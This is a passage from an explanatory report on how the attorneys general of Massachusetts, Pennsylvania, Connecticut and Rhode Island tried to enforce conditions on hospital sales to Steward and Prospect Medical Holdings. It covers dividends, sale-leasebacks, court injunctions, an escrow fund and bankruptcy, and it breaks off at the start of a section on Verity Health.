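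CommonWealth Beacon, a Massachusetts news outlet, reported that this was not the first agreement with the state that Steward had broken, and said the company had in effect dared officials to stop it. The emergency room did stay open longer than the settlement required. Steward planned to close it in November 2020, when the state Department of Public Health found that it was a necessary service and demanded a plan for how patients would get care afterwards.

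### After the monitoring ended

The five years of monitoring for the Caritas hospitals ended in November 2015. In September 2016 Steward agreed to its deal with Medical Properties Trust, a company that owns hospital buildings and rents them to the firms that run them. Medical Properties Trust invested about $1.25 billion, mostly by buying Steward's hospital buildings or lending against them. A deal like this gives a hospital chain cash immediately, but the chain then owes rent every month, however few patients it has, and can no longer borrow against the buildings.

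In 2020, Cerberus handed control of Steward to a group of Steward's doctors led by its chief executive, Ralph de la Torre. The 2010 terms required Steward to make sure that any successor took on whatever obligations had not yet expired. But by 2020, the promise to keep Morton open was the only one of its kind still in force, and it had about a year left.

On 2 February 2024, amid reports of unpaid bills, Steward said it had no plans to close any of its Massachusetts hospitals, as Monica Sager reported in *'Could have predicted': Steward downfall started with former AG* (2024). On 6 May it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, in which a company keeps operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. On 31 August it closed Carney Hospital in Boston and Nashoba Valley Medical Center in Ayer.

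### Would longer monitoring have prevented it?

The sale-leaseback came soon after the monitoring stopped, but more years of monitoring would mainly have produced more reports. The office had already found and published in 2015 that Steward had two days' cash and owed more than it owned, but it had no power to act on those findings.

Longer promises to keep hospitals open would not have saved the two that closed in 2024 either. Carney was one of the original six, and the longest term proposed in 2010 would have expired in November 2020. Even while a promise was in force, Carney might have qualified for the exception that Coakley allowed in the fourth and fifth years, because it lost between $9 million and $10 million a year from 2012 through 2014. Steward could then have closed it lawfully after the review and notice.

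Nashoba had no such promise. Steward bought it in 2011 from another for-profit company, and the Massachusetts review covered only sales by nonprofits. The 2010 agreement provided for purchases like this, but it required Steward only to continue whatever charity care and community programmes the previous owner had been obliged to provide.

A longer ban on selling might have made a difference. The seven-year ban that some people asked for would have run until November 2017 and covered the sale-leaseback. The ban applied to selling "all or substantially all of the assets" of any Caritas hospital. Steward could have argued that a hospital that sells its building keeps its equipment, staff and patients, and so has not sold substantially all of its assets. It had already raised $100 million from medical office buildings in 2012, during the three-year ban, and the monitors reported no breach. Still,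 a longer ban would have given the attorney general grounds to go to court before the money changed hands. Massachusetts has since turned to legislation, enacting a statute on hospital ownership in January 2025.

Stopping the sale-leaseback might not have saved Steward. It was already losing money when it owned most of its buildings, and it would have needed another source of cash. In 2015 the state attributed the losses partly to the market. Insurers paid community hospitals less than the famous Boston ones, and Steward treated a large share of older and poorer patients, whose public insurance pays less than private insurance. Steward also blamed insurance brokers, who it said had no incentive to sell the cheaper plans built around its hospitals.

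The best case for Cerberus is that Caritas was likely to close at least one hospital if it found no buyer, and all six were still open five years after the sale. Cerberus also took out little money during the monitored years. But that record stops at the end of 2014, and the sale-leaseback came later, when the attorney general no longer had a contractual right to block it. A guarantee from Cerberus in 2010 would have given the state someone with money to sue over Quincy. It would have helped with the later closures only if the promises had still been in force. Even then, Steward's bankruptcy would have raised the question of whether the conditions survived it, an issue that also came up in the Verity Health case in California.

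## Prospect Medical Holdings in Pennsylvania and Connecticut: promises without money set aside

In 2016 Prospect Medical Holdings, a hospital chain based in California, promised to keep the hospitals it was buying near Philadelphia open for ten years. When it moved to convert one of them in 2022, a judge ordered it to maintain every service there, but within four weeks the hospital had to stop admitting patients. Prospect filed for bankruptcy in January 2025, and the rest of the Pennsylvania system closed later that year. Its promises in Connecticut covered shorter periods, and most had expired before the hospitals' finances became an emergency.

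### Paying the owners

Leonard Green & Partners, a private equity firm in Los Angeles, bought control of Prospect in 2010 for $205 million, according to ProPublica. The deal was a leveraged buyout, in which the buyer borrows much of the price and the acquired company carries the debt. Prospect later added 16 hospitals in four years, including nonprofit systems on the East Coast.

A January 2025 Senate Budget Committee staff report found that Prospect paid its investors $645 million while Leonard Green owned 61 percent of the company. Leonard Green received $424 million of this, plus more than $13 million in fees. ProPublica reported that Prospect's chief executive, Sam Lee, made $128 million and a second executive made $94 million, which together roughly equal the rest of the $645 million.

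The largest payment came in 2018, when Prospect borrowed $1.12 billion and gave $457 million of it to shareholders, as BloombergQuint's *PE-Owned Hospitals Paid Owners Millions and Got Low Care Ratings* reported. Rhode Island's attorney general, Peter Neronha, later calculated that this sum equalled about 60 days of Prospect's operating expenses, at a time when the company had one day's worth of cash (quoted by the watchdog group Private Equity Stakeholder Project, 2022). By the end of 2018, cash was so short that Leonard Green and some of Prospect's managers had to put $41 million back in.

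In 2019 Prospect sold hospital buildings in California, Connecticut and Pennsylvania to Medical Properties Trust and rented them back. Medical Properties Trust had made a similar deal with Steward three years earlier. Healthcare Dive put the price of the Prospect deal at $1.55 billion, and Prospect used the proceeds to pay off more than $1 billion of loans. In effect, the sale of the buildings paid for the dividend and left the hospitals owing rent.

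Audited figures in a decision by the Rhode Island Attorney General show that Prospect's assets exceeded its liabilities by about $67 million in 2017, but that by September 2020 it had assets of $2.0 billion and liabilities of $3.1 billion. The dividend explains less than half of that decline, so operating losses and other obligations must account for much of it. Leonard Green sold its stake in 2021 and has disputed the Senate report's findings.

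### What Prospect promised at Crozer

Crozer-Keystone Health System was a nonprofit group of hospitals in Delaware County, just outside Philadelphia. Prospect signed the purchase agreement in January 2016, and the agreement took effect that July. *CKHS, Inc. v. Prospect Medical Holdings, Inc* (Justice Mundy, 2025), a Pennsylvania Supreme Court decision, sets out the main promises about services. Prospect had to preserve "key service lines", including emergency medicine, until July 2021, and to consult a local advisory board before making significant changes after that. Until July 2026, it could not close any of the hospitals unless both the advisory board and the Foundation for Delaware County, which represents the interests of the nonprofit seller, consented.

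The written terms of these promises were stronger than those in Kansas City or Massachusetts. The Kansas City foundation had to establish that it had a right to sue, but the Crozer agreement named the Pennsylvania foundation and entitled it to injunctions even though it was not a party. The state's attorney general also had concerns about the sale and agreed to it only after a county court put certain conditions in an order, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Henry Sues Prospect Medical Holdings over Breach of Contract* (2024).

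The exceptions were generous, however. Judge Ceisler (2023) quotes the clause in full in *CKHS, Inc. v. Prospect Medical Holdings, Inc*, an earlier Commonwealth Court ruling in the same case. The clause barred Prospect from selling a hospital or any campus that provided inpatient acute care, so the foundation might have argued that it covered the 2019 sale-leaseback. But it exempted any transaction that did not relate "solely or principally" to the Crozer assets, and Prospect had sold property in three states. The clause also did not restrict the 2018 dividend, because borrowing money to pay shareholders is neither a sale nor a closure.

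### Twenty-seven days of an injunction

On 21 September 2022 Prospect announced that it would turn Delaware County Memorial Hospital, in Drexel Hill, into a behavioural health hospital, and told all the hospital's employees that they would lose their jobs. It had not obtained the foundation's consent.

The foundation sued a week later, and the attorney general's office joined the case. The county's judges recused themselves, so a visiting judge, Robert Shenkin, heard the evidence. On 11 October, within three weeks of the announcement, he granted a preliminary (temporary) injunction requiring Prospect to maintain all the hospital's existing services and avoid doing anything that would harm them.

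Prospect asked Shenkin to lift the injunction because it could not find enough staff to comply, and he refused. On 4 November the state Department of Health ordered the hospital to suspend emergency care and stop admitting patients from 7 November, because it could no longer provide adequate diagnostic imaging. The injunction had kept the hospital operating for 27 days.

The attorney general's office then asked Shenkin to consider holding Prospect in contempt for failing to staff the hospital. He scheduled a hearing for 15 December. A week before the hearing, the Commonwealth Court suspended most of the injunction while Prospect appealed, and Shenkin postponed it indefinitely. Prospect still had to make "good faith reasonable efforts" to hire enough people for the health department to lift its suspension, but the hospital never reopened.

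Prospect claimed that the health department's suspension made the injunction impossible to obey. Ceisler answered that Prospect could comply with both by hiring enough staff. That was true, but Prospect had already told all its staff there that they would soon be dismissed, and many had probably looked for other jobs. The judge's power to order Prospect to run an imaging department didn't extend to making radiographers stay.

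The purchase agreement made this problem worse because it allowed any closure "required by a Government Entity", even if the owner had caused the conditions that led to it. An owner that wanted to leave could let staffing fall until the health department had to intervene to protect patients. The courts did not find that Prospect had done this deliberately. A better clause would have excluded closures that resulted from the owner's failure to staff or maintain the hospital.

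### Winning the appeal too late

In May 2023 the Commonwealth Court reversed the injunction by two votes to one. The dispute was over irreparable harm, which means harm that money cannot adequately repair. Showing such harm is one of six requirements for getting a preliminary injunction in Pennsylvania.

The foundation relied on a clause in which Prospect had agreed that any breach would cause irreparable damage, and on testimony from Melissa Lyon, the county's public health director, who had 22 years of experience. Lyon said that removing a place where people get care almost always worsens their health, especially if they are old or poor, because they struggle to reach and use an unfamiliar hospital. The Commonwealth Court majority found her testimony too speculative because she had collected no data on this closure and had not seen Prospect's transition plan.

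The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 22 January 2025. Mundy wrote that appeals judges should ask only whether the trial judge had "apparently reasonable grounds", and Lyon's testimony provided them. Requiring precise data would often defeat the purpose of a preliminary injunction, since nobody can measure how a closure affects patients before it happens.

The court was more cautious about the clause. Parties to a contract cannot force a judge to grant an injunction by agreeing in advance that a breach will cause irreparable harm, but the judge can treat their agreement as evidence. Attorneys general often ask for such clauses in conversions, and Steward had made a similar concession in Massachusetts. Under the Pennsylvania court's reasoning, an enforcer with such a clause should still bring a witness who can describe the harm.

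Prospect also argued that it was changing the hospital's services, which the agreement allowed after five years, rather than closing the hospital. The Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding who was right about the contract. By then it hardly mattered, as WHYY's *Too late* explained, because Prospect had filed for bankruptcy 11 days earlier and the hospital had been shut for more than two years.

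In October 2023 the foundation had also reached a tentative deal with Prospect to pause the lawsuit for 270 days while Prospect tried to sell Crozer, according to local broadcaster WHYY. The pause made sense because only a new owner was likely to run the hospitals for long. But at least two agreements to sell Crozer fell through.

### The attorney general asks for a receiver

By October 2024 Prospect had also closed Springfield Hospital. Only Crozer-Chester Medical Center and Taylor Hospital were still open, and together they treated more than 500 patients a day. Prospect then told state officials that it intended to end trauma, maternity and burn care at Crozer-Chester after 20 November. The attorney general said in a complaint that the hospital could not survive these cuts, according to Delco Today's *Pennsylvania Attorney General Seeks State Control of Crozer Health* (2024).

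Attorney General Michelle Henry sued Prospect late that month. She alleged that it had diverted more than $450 million to investors, partly through deals such as the sale-leaseback, and had left Crozer with an extra $35 million a year in rent. She also accused it of underfunding Crozer retirees' pensions. Her office asked the court for an injunction to preserve existing services and for a receiver to run the system. It also wanted Prospect to pay the operating costs until a new owner took over.

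The request for money mattered most because a receiver would inherit the unpaid bills and the rent. A buyer might trust a receiver's figures more than Prospect's, but if Prospect could not fund the hospitals in the meantime, the receiver would need money from someone else.

Crozer was short of basic services by January 2025, before staff knew who the receiver would be. A company that transported patients between the hospitals had asked for a $150,000 retainer to continue and then left. The president of the paramedics' union told WHYY that her nightly calls had tripled as a result. Some other suppliers insisted on opening new accounts, which delayed deliveries.

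The foundation ended up helping to pay for the hospitals. On 19 March 2025, a Delaware County judge barred it from giving Prospect or related companies any more money to run them, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The judge ruled in a lawsuit that Donald Delson, a local resident, had filed that same day, and the court called an emergency hearing on the ruling for the next day.

There are good arguments on both sides of that case. The foundation's money is charitable, and a gift to an insolvent chain may pay the chain's earlier debts instead of keeping a ward open. But withholding the money risked losing the hospitals that the foundation had fought to protect. The Pennsylvania foundation was paying to keep the buyer's hospitals open, whereas in Kansas City the buyer had paid the foundation there for breaking its promises. Crozer closed later in 2025, more than a year before the promise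 to keep its hospitals open would have expired, counting from the March ruling.

### Connecticut's conditions protected the donations

Prospect also bought three Connecticut hospitals. Two of them, Manchester Memorial and Rockville General, belonged to Eastern Connecticut Health Network, a nonprofit that had lost more than $10 million in 2001 and had been postponing capital investment ever since. The Connecticut Office of the Attorney General's *In re Application for Asset Purchase by Prospect Medical Holdings, Inc* (2016) approved the sale in June of that year for $105 million before adjustments.

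Prospect pledged to spend at least $75 million on capital items over five years and to run both hospitals as acute care hospitals for at least three. It also had to keep the network's charity care policies or adopt ones at least as favourable to patients. It needed separate state permission to end a hospital service, even after those three years.

The attorney general added 16 conditions, but most concerned donated money. For example, they specified who would hold the network's endowments and when a court had to approve a change in an endowment's purpose. The nonprofit that remained after the sale, Legacy ECHN, had to report its income and spending every quarter. Prospect and the seller also had to submit the signed contract and a final accounting of the deal. The conditions did not require Prospect to report on the $75 million and did not limit its dividends or debt.

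This follows from how Connecticut divided the review. The attorney general examined the fairness of the sale and the charitable assets, while a separate state office assessed the effects on access to care and its quality. The attorney general's office did its part thoroughly and hired a second financial expert to check the price. Officials had also asked about reports that Prospect itself was for sale. But the conversion law's test for risky financing covered the nonprofit's assets in the transaction, not how much the buyer might borrow two years later.

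The sale was also unlikely to create a foundation that could afford to sue. The attorney general's office expected little or none of the $105 million to remain after the seller met its obligations, so the new foundation would have to rely on donations.

The promise to keep acute care ran until mid-2019 at the earliest, and the capital pledge until mid-2021. The evidence on what Prospect did in the meantime is patchy and doesn't show whether it spent the $75 million. Some of it also comes from people in conflict with the company. Staff described cuts in supplies, broken elevators and rusty stretchers, according to a March 2026 report from the Office of Senator Chris Murphy. Yale New Haven Health, a nonprofit hospital system that had agreed to buy the hospitals, accused Prospect of mismanaging them and failing to invest.

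### The sale to Yale

Yale New Haven Health agreed in 2022 to buy all three hospitals for $435 million. The state took 16 months to review the deal. In August 2023, with the sale still pending, a cyberattack badly disrupted the hospitals, and the following month their presidents warned Governor Ned Lamont that their finances were dire. Yale asked the state for $80 million towards the purchase, but Lamont was reluctant to spend public money on it.

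Yale sued in 2024 to get out of the agreement, and Prospect countersued. Yale agreed to pay $45 million, about a tenth of the original price, to settle. The payment gave Prospect's bankruptcy estate some cash, but the hospitals had lost the buyer that was supposed to rescue them.

Connecticut entered the bankruptcy as both a regulator and a creditor. Prospect owed it more than $67 million in taxes on hospital revenue and had not paid them since March 2022, CT Mirror reported. The state's two roles conflicted, because any back taxes it collected would leave the hospitals with less to spend on nurses. Legacy ECHN, which controls a large bequest to Manchester Memorial, was also among Prospect's 30 biggest creditors.

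Connecticut already had an independent monitor at Waterbury Hospital, Prospect's third hospital in the state, and planned to increase oversight at Manchester. Attorney General William Tong said the bankruptcy did not change Prospect's obligations to patients. Legally he had a point, because a company in Chapter 11 still has to follow health and safety rules. The state could also review any new buyer, but the threat to refuse one is much weaker when the hospital might close without a sale.

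### Prospect's explanation

Prospect blamed the hospitals' circumstances more than its own decisions. Crozer said that Delaware County Memorial had consistently lost money, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) found that the hospital's inpatient discharges had halved in ten years, to 5,662 in 2021. In court, Prospect argued that converting the hospital was necessary to keep it from closing altogether and would provide mental health care the county needed. The company also told ProPublica that 80 percent of its revenue came from Medicare and Medicaid, whose low rates had also hurt Steward.

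When it filed for bankruptcy, Prospect said it would sell its operations outside California and concentrate on its home state. Its chief executive, Von Crockett, said the sales would ensure that the other hospitals got the financial support they needed.

Much of this is credible. The Connecticut hospitals were struggling long before Prospect bought them, and falling patient numbers would have been a problem for any owner of Delaware County Memorial. But Prospect knew the hospitals were weak when it paid the 2018 dividend, and it borrowed the $457 million to pay it. Without the dividend, Prospect would have owed lenders that much less, and it could have sold fewer buildings or kept some of the proceeds for repairs. That might not have saved every hospital, but it would have given Prospect more time to find buyers while the hospitals were still worth buying.

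### Why a court could not keep the hospitals open

A hospital needs cash every week for wages, drugs and equipment. An injunction requires the owner to keep providing care, but it does not oblige suppliers to extend credit or employees to work without pay. When the owner runs out of money, suppliers and employees start to leave, and the health department may then have to stop admissions because the hospital has become unsafe.

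Contempt is of little use at that point. A profitable company may obey to avoid a daily fine, but an insolvent hospital would have to pay the fine with cash it needs for payroll. A judge may also be unwilling to punish an owner that can show it is unable to comply. Bankruptcy limits the options further because it automatically pauses most lawsuits and debt collection. A state can usually continue to enforce its health and safety rules, but it has to pursue a money judgment through the bankruptcy like other creditors.

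The people who had received Prospect's dividends still had money, but collecting it would have been difficult. Courts can sometimes order the return of payments that left a company unable to pay its debts, but the time limit under state law is often about four years, and Prospect filed for bankruptcy more than six years after the 2018 dividend. If Leonard Green had signed a guarantee in 2016, it would have avoided most of that difficulty.

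A court can sometimes require security after the sale. In the Crozer litigation, a judge ordered Prospect to put more than $20 million into escrow, or secure it in some other way, according to Lamb McErlane, the foundation's law firm. But the money was for three years of rent and taxes on medical buildings in Springfield, not for emergency care in Drexel Hill. A state has a much better chance of getting money for hospital operations while the owner still needs its approval, as Rhode Island did when it made escrow a condition of Leonard Green's exit from Prospect.

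## Prospect in Rhode Island: escrow, a monitor and a court order

Prospect also owned two hospitals in Rhode Island, Roger Williams Medical Center in Providence and Our Lady of Fatima Hospital in North Providence. In June 2021 the state's attorney general, Peter Neronha, let Leonard Green sell its stake in Prospect only if the two companies first set aside $80 million for these hospitals. Prospect's bankruptcy nearly closed them, but part of that money paid their running costs while a nonprofit buyer looked for financing. The buyer took over in March 2026, with both hospitals still open.

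### A sale between for-profit owners

The charitable sale took place in 2014, when Prospect bought the hospitals through a joint venture with a local nonprofit. In the 2021 deal, two Prospect executives, Sam Lee and David Topper, who already owned about 40 percent of the company, wanted to buy out Leonard Green and the other shareholders for $11.9 million. Rhode Island Attorney General Neronha's *Decision* (2021) left out five of the statutory review criteria because every party was a for-profit company and none held charitable assets.

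Unlike the California and Massachusetts review laws at the time, Rhode Island's Hospital Conversions Act also covers changes in who owns or controls a for-profit hospital. When the buyer is a for-profit company, the attorney general can impose any conditions related to the Act's purposes, including a minimum investment in the hospital.

Prospect had made the investments it promised in 2014, and Neronha's office had verified this. The danger in 2021 came from the parent company's finances. The hospitals relied on Prospect to cover their losses, and Prospect swept up their cash every day. In September 2020, even with federal pandemic money, Prospect had 82 cents in liquid assets for every dollar it owed in the short term.

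James Carris, an accountant advising Neronha, expected a cash crisis at Prospect within 18 to 24 months. He recommended that Prospect fund any financial conditions in advance, or otherwise protect them in case it had to restructure. His forecast was about right, and by the first half of 2023 Prospect could not pay its rent in California, Connecticut and Pennsylvania.

If Neronha had refused the sale, Leonard Green would have stayed on as majority owner with the same debts, and the hospitals would have gained nothing. He had leverage because Leonard Green wanted to leave and needed his approval. He said in the Rhode Island Attorney General's *Attorney General imposes unprecedented conditions on hospital ownership change* (2021) that he had insisted on upfront money, "not mere verbal promises".

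Leonard Green's share of the $80 million was $34.8 million, almost three times the price of the shares. That included $10 million it would otherwise have received from the sale. But the $34.8 million was only about 8 percent of the $424 million in dividends the firm had received from Prospect, and the firm could get it back if Prospect met the conditions.

### How the fund worked

The $80 million consisted of three accounts:

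- $41 million secured Prospect's promise to invest in the hospitals. Leonard Green provided $26.8 million of this and Prospect $14.2 million.
- $27 million, all from Prospect, secured the repayment of advances that Medicare had paid the hospitals during the pandemic.
- $12 million secured compliance with the conditions as a whole. Leonard Green provided $8 million and Prospect $4 million.

Prospect had to replace its cash with letters of credit by 15 August 2021. A letter of credit is a bank's own promise to pay when the beneficiary asks. Leonard Green could use either cash or letters of credit.

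Prospect could not draw on the fund for ordinary expenses. Neronha could order a payment if he determined that Prospect had broken a financial condition, cut essential services or become insolvent. The money would go to a trustee he chose, who would hold it for the hospitals. He normally had to give Prospect ten days' notice, but if a hospital was about to close, he could act within two business days.

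In Kansas City, the foundation had to sue HCA and wait more than seven years for the money. In Rhode Island the money was already in escrow, so Prospect would have had to go to court if it objected to a payment. The arrangement also prepared for a Prospect bankruptcy, in which cash in the company's own bank account would have been available to its other creditors. Prospect could not use the hospitals' revenue or borrow against their assets to pay into the fund, so the hospitals did not bear the cost of protecting themselves.

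The fund was supposed to shrink. Prospect and Leonard Green could get back $8 million of the investment account in autumn 2021 and another $6 million or $7 million after each September until 2026. If Prospect broke a condition, it had to fix the problem before that year's release.

This gave Prospect a reason to comply, but it also meant the hospitals' protection would shrink even if the parent company was getting weaker. If Prospect had met every condition until it filed for bankruptcy in January 2025, and the hospitals had repaid the Medicare advances, only about $25 million of the original $80 million would have been left.

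### Keeping cash and buildings in the hospitals

Prospect also had to cover the hospitals' operating losses and invest at least $72 million in them by September 2026. Up to $27 million of that could come from clean-energy loans the hospitals had already taken out. Prospect had to make the payments on those loans as long as it owned the hospitals.

A promise to cover losses is worth much less if the owner can take the money back in fees. Prospect had a contract to manage the Rhode Island hospitals for a fee, and Leonard Green had charged Prospect for advice that Prospect seldom used. Neronha required Prospect to end the contract and barred it from charging the hospitals management fees, including those already accrued.

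Prospect also needed Neronha's approval to sell, transfer or mortgage any of the hospitals' property worth more than $100,000. Steward's buildings in Massachusetts had no such protection by 2016, and the clause at Crozer had a large exception.

Prospect's Rhode Island hospitals faced an immediate threat of a sale-leaseback. This would happen if Prospect failed to repay or renegotiate a loan of about $113 million that it had taken from Medical Properties Trust in 2019. Neronha made Prospect postpone the repayment date to April 2026 and remove the sale-leaseback option. Any later transfer of the hospitals' assets would need a new review.

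Until 30 September 2026, Prospect had to keep both hospitals open and continue providing specified essential services, from emergency departments to home care. It needed the state health department's approval to cut any of these services substantially.

### The monitor and the unpaid bills

Within 50 days of the end of each quarter, Prospect had to send Neronha financial statements, certified by its chief financial officer, for itself and for the company that ran the Rhode Island hospitals. Audited accounts were due every February. Neronha hired the accounting firm RSM US, at Prospect's expense, to review this information and report to him every quarter and every year.

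The monitors in Massachusetts had also reported that Steward was short of cash, but Steward had not promised to hold any particular amount. Prospect's conditions, by contrast, required it to send the hospitals cash if their accounts payable (unpaid bills) went beyond 90 days. It had to send enough to bring them back under 90 days by the next quarterly measurement.

The wording could have been clearer, because accountants often use "accounts payable days outstanding" for an average across all of a company's bills. An average can stay below 90 days while some suppliers wait much longer. Neronha applied the test to individual overdue bills. Prospect later asked him to waive the condition, so it apparently did not think that using an average would put it in compliance.

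Rhode Island Attorney General Neronha reported the monitoring findings in *The Attorney General's Petition to Enforce Decision Under the Hospital Conversions Act*, which he filed in the state's Superior Court on 8 November 2023. At the end of March, bills at least 90 days overdue came to more than $11 million. His office demanded that Prospect pay them, but the total rose to $18.9 million by the end of September and more than $24 million a month later.

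These figures came from Prospect itself, just as HCA and Steward had supplied their own. But Neronha also heard from hospital employees, who said they could not get some surgical supplies in time and had cancelled elective operations. A heating and air-conditioning contractor told him Prospect owed it $108,422 for repairs going back to late 2022. A Georgetown University study described in Becker's Hospital Review's *Private equity firm drained $658M from safety-net hospitals in 3 states* found that Prospect's Rhode Island business was behind on payments to more than 800 suppliers, and that more than 250 had started to demand cash on delivery.

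Neronha acknowledged that a cyberattack in August 2023 had delayed Prospect's insurance claims and made its finances worse, but the March figure shows that the problem had begun months earlier. The hospitals' overdue bills kept growing even after Prospect received new financing from Medical Properties Trust in May, under an agreement worth $375 million, according to the petition. Prospect assured Neronha that the agreement did not put the Rhode Island properties at risk, but by November it had not given him a copy.

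On 3 November Prospect asked Neronha to waive the 90-day condition until the end of March 2024. He sued five days later.

### What Neronha asked the court to do

The Hospital Conversions Act allows the attorney general to "seek immediate relief in the superior court" to enforce any condition of an approval. Neronha based his petition on the breaches and did not separately argue irreparable harm, the issue that had divided the judges in the Crozer case.

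He accused Prospect of breaking eleven conditions and asked the court to order it to pay every bill more than 90 days overdue, restore the hospitals' ability to order supplies and comply with the 2021 decision until it expired. He also asked for a penalty of up to $2 million per violation. If the court had counted one violation for each condition, the maximum would have been $22 million, almost as much as the overdue bills. That is a stronger deterrent than California's hospital-sale law provides. But Prospect was short of cash, so a penalty could also have left less for the suppliers.

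Neronha could have drawn on the fund, because failing the 90-day test was one of the grounds for a payment. He instead asked the court to make Prospect pay, which was reasonable while Prospect could still raise money elsewhere. Using the fund would have relieved Prospect of its debts and left the hospitals with less protection if the company became insolvent.

The disadvantage was that suppliers had to keep waiting. The lawsuit had still not solved the problem by June 2024, more than seven months later. Neronha was still telling Prospect that it had to pay the overdue bills before it could sell the hospitals.

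### Forty conditions for the next owner

The Centurion Foundation, a Georgia nonprofit, had been trying to buy the hospitals since 2022. It had little experience owning hospitals and planned to raise the money by selling bonds. Its first application, in May 2023, was incomplete. Centurion and Prospect submitted another that November, six days after Neronha sued.

Neronha approved the sale on 20 June 2024 with 40 conditions. According to the Rhode Island Attorney General's *Attorney General imposes significant conditions on proposed hospital ownership change* (2024), Prospect first had to comply with the 2021 decision and correct safety violations, including by repairing a roof. Centurion could collect its management fee only while the parties met all the conditions. It also had to work with a turnaround consultant Neronha approved, and the new system could not mortgage its assets without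 his permission.

The most demanding conditions were financial. Prospect and Centurion had to guarantee $80 million in cash for the new hospital system, even if the bonds raised less. They also had to put $66.8 million into a separate support fund. Prospect could count the roughly $47 million left in the 2021 fund towards this, so the two still had to find about $20 million.

If Prospect had met all its conditions and the hospitals had repaid the Medicare advances, the original schedule would have left about $32 million in the fund by then, rather than $47 million. The actual balance is close to what would remain if the Medicare account and the first $8 million had been returned and Prospect had failed to earn any later release. Prospect's breaches therefore seem to have kept about $15 million in the fund.

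### Bankruptcy and the missed deadlines

Centurion still had not completed the purchase when Prospect filed for Chapter 11 in Dallas in January 2025. Neronha said in *Attorney General Neronha addresses news of Prospect bankruptcy* (Rhode Island Attorney General, 2025) that the filing had been "looming for some time" and that Prospect still planned to sell to Centurion.

By October the money had not arrived, and Prospect asked the court for permission to close the hospitals unless the state found another buyer or took them over. The 2021 decision required Prospect to keep the hospitals open for almost another year. But Prospect had more than 100,000 creditors, and every month of losses in Rhode Island left less money to repay them.

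In early December Neronha and the lawyers for Prospect's bankruptcy estate agreed on a final schedule that gave Centurion until 15 January 2026 to close the deal. If Centurion missed that deadline, Prospect could hand the hospitals over to the state on 30 January and have no further obligations. In the meantime the 2021 fund would cover millions of dollars in running costs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *R.I. weighing options for Prospect hospitals after nonprofit buyer misses deadline*.

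Centurion missed the court-ordered deadline. *Transfer of Roger Williams, Fatima hospitals to state ownership*, in the local newspaper Providence Business News, reported that credit rating agencies had pointed to Centurion's inexperience and to federal funding cuts hurting hospitals nationwide. Investors were reluctant to buy the bonds. The state did not seem ready to take over either. Governor Daniel McKee's proposed budget, published the day before the deadline, contained no money for the hospitals.

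Centurion then told state leaders that four large investors would buy the bonds if Rhode Island created an $18 million reserve. The state would have to pay only if Centurion could not make a bond payment and had used up its own $9 million reserve. The legislature approved the $18 million in February. Voghel's *Centurion secures bond agreements, poised to close deal* reports that Neronha continued to use the 2021 fund to keep the hospitals open through several extensions.

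On 2 March the bankruptcy judge set one more deadline, 6 March. Centurion's law firm, Hall Render (2026), confirmed that the purchase closed that day. The bonds raised $101 million for the purchase and working capital.

The figures below show the fund's actual and originally scheduled balances over these five years, in millions of dollars. The scheduled figures after 2021 assume the hospitals had repaid the Medicare advances.

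| Date | Planned balance if Prospect complied | Actual balance |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021: Neronha approves Leonard Green's exit | 80 | 80 |
| June 2024: Neronha approves the sale to Centurion | 32 | About 47 |
| December 2025: agreement to use the fund for running costs | 18 | Falling as the fund pays running costs |
| March 2026: Centurion takes over | 18 | Reduced by further payments during the extensions |

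Providence Business News' *Centurion Foundation buys Roger Williams, Fatima hospitals* reported McKee as saying that the hospitals could not have stayed open through the bankruptcy without the fund. He was speaking at a celebration of the deal, but his claim is plausible because Prospect wanted to close the hospitals in October and Centurion did not have its money until March. Pennsylvania had no comparable fund when Prospect ran out of cash at Crozer, and the local foundation had to help pay the bills.

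The comparison with Crozer isn't perfect. Crozer was also paying rent on buildings that Prospect had sold, while Rhode Island had kept its hospitals out of that deal. Rhode Island also had a buyer that kept trying for four years. The fund could cover the hospitals' losses during a few months of delay, but not indefinitely.

### Did the conditions make a rescue harder?

Neronha arguably asked for too much in 2024. Prospect was close to insolvency and Centurion had little money of its own, yet they had to guarantee $80 million and find another $20 million or so for the support fund. A buyer with other options might have withdrawn. Centurion turned out to be the only interested buyer, and the purchase took more than 20 months to close after Neronha approved it. During that time, the hospitals used up money that Neronha had intended for their new owner.

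Neronha argued that the conditions were needed because the application did not provide enough money to run the hospitals and had no credible plan to end their losses. Waiving the $80 million would not have fixed either problem. It might have let Centurion close sooner, but the hospitals could then have run out of cash under a nonprofit owner, without Leonard Green to contribute to another fund.

The financing delays also had other causes. Even before Neronha imposed any conditions, Centurion lacked the money to buy the hospitals, and the rating agencies were concerned about Centurion's experience and federal cuts. Buyers for Prospect's hospitals in Pennsylvania and Connecticut backed out too. Another buyer may have looked at the Rhode Island conditions and decided not to bid, but the evidence better supports the view that few organisations wanted to buy loss-making hospitals.

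The stronger criticism concerns where the money came from. In 2021 Prospect provided $45.2 million of the fund, and the other $34.8 million came from an investor that had already made a large profit and was leaving. In 2024 Neronha demanded money from Prospect, which was close to insolvency, and from a buyer that had to borrow. The hospitals now have to support that debt. Bond payments will be $12 million to $18 million a year and total $408 million over 30 years, according to a state analysis cited in Providence Business News' *TO THE RESCUE?*. Public money also backs part of the security, so taxpayers could lose up to $18 million if Centurion cannot pay.

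### The hospitals in autumn 2026

Centurion aims to break even in its first year. It told legislators that tax exemptions, a federal drug discount programme and changes to the hospitals' operations could save or bring in a combined $75 million a year. Neronha has already warned that the new managers are moving too slowly. The first interest payment on the bonds was due on 1 October 2026.

In September a major union was disputing the closure of a home health agency (Donnis, 2026, *After deal to keep hospitals open, Rhode Island union disputes closure*). The 2021 decision barred Prospect from cutting home care and other essential services without the health department's approval. But Neronha said in 2024 that the decision would bind Prospect only until the sale closed, so any protection for home care now has to come from the conditions on Centurion or from general health law.

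## Verity Health in California: whether conditions survive bankruptcy

In 2015 California's attorney general approved the rescue of six Catholic hospitals on conditions meant to bind every later owner. The hospitals' parent, renamed Verity Health, filed for Chapter 11 less than three years later and sold most of them. Judge Ernest Robles, who oversaw the bankruptcy in Los Angeles, ruled three times that a buyer could take hospitals free of conditions it had not accepted. One of those sales collapsed anyway. In another, the attorney general settled the day after the ruling and regained part of what he had lost.

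### From the Daughters of Charity to Verity

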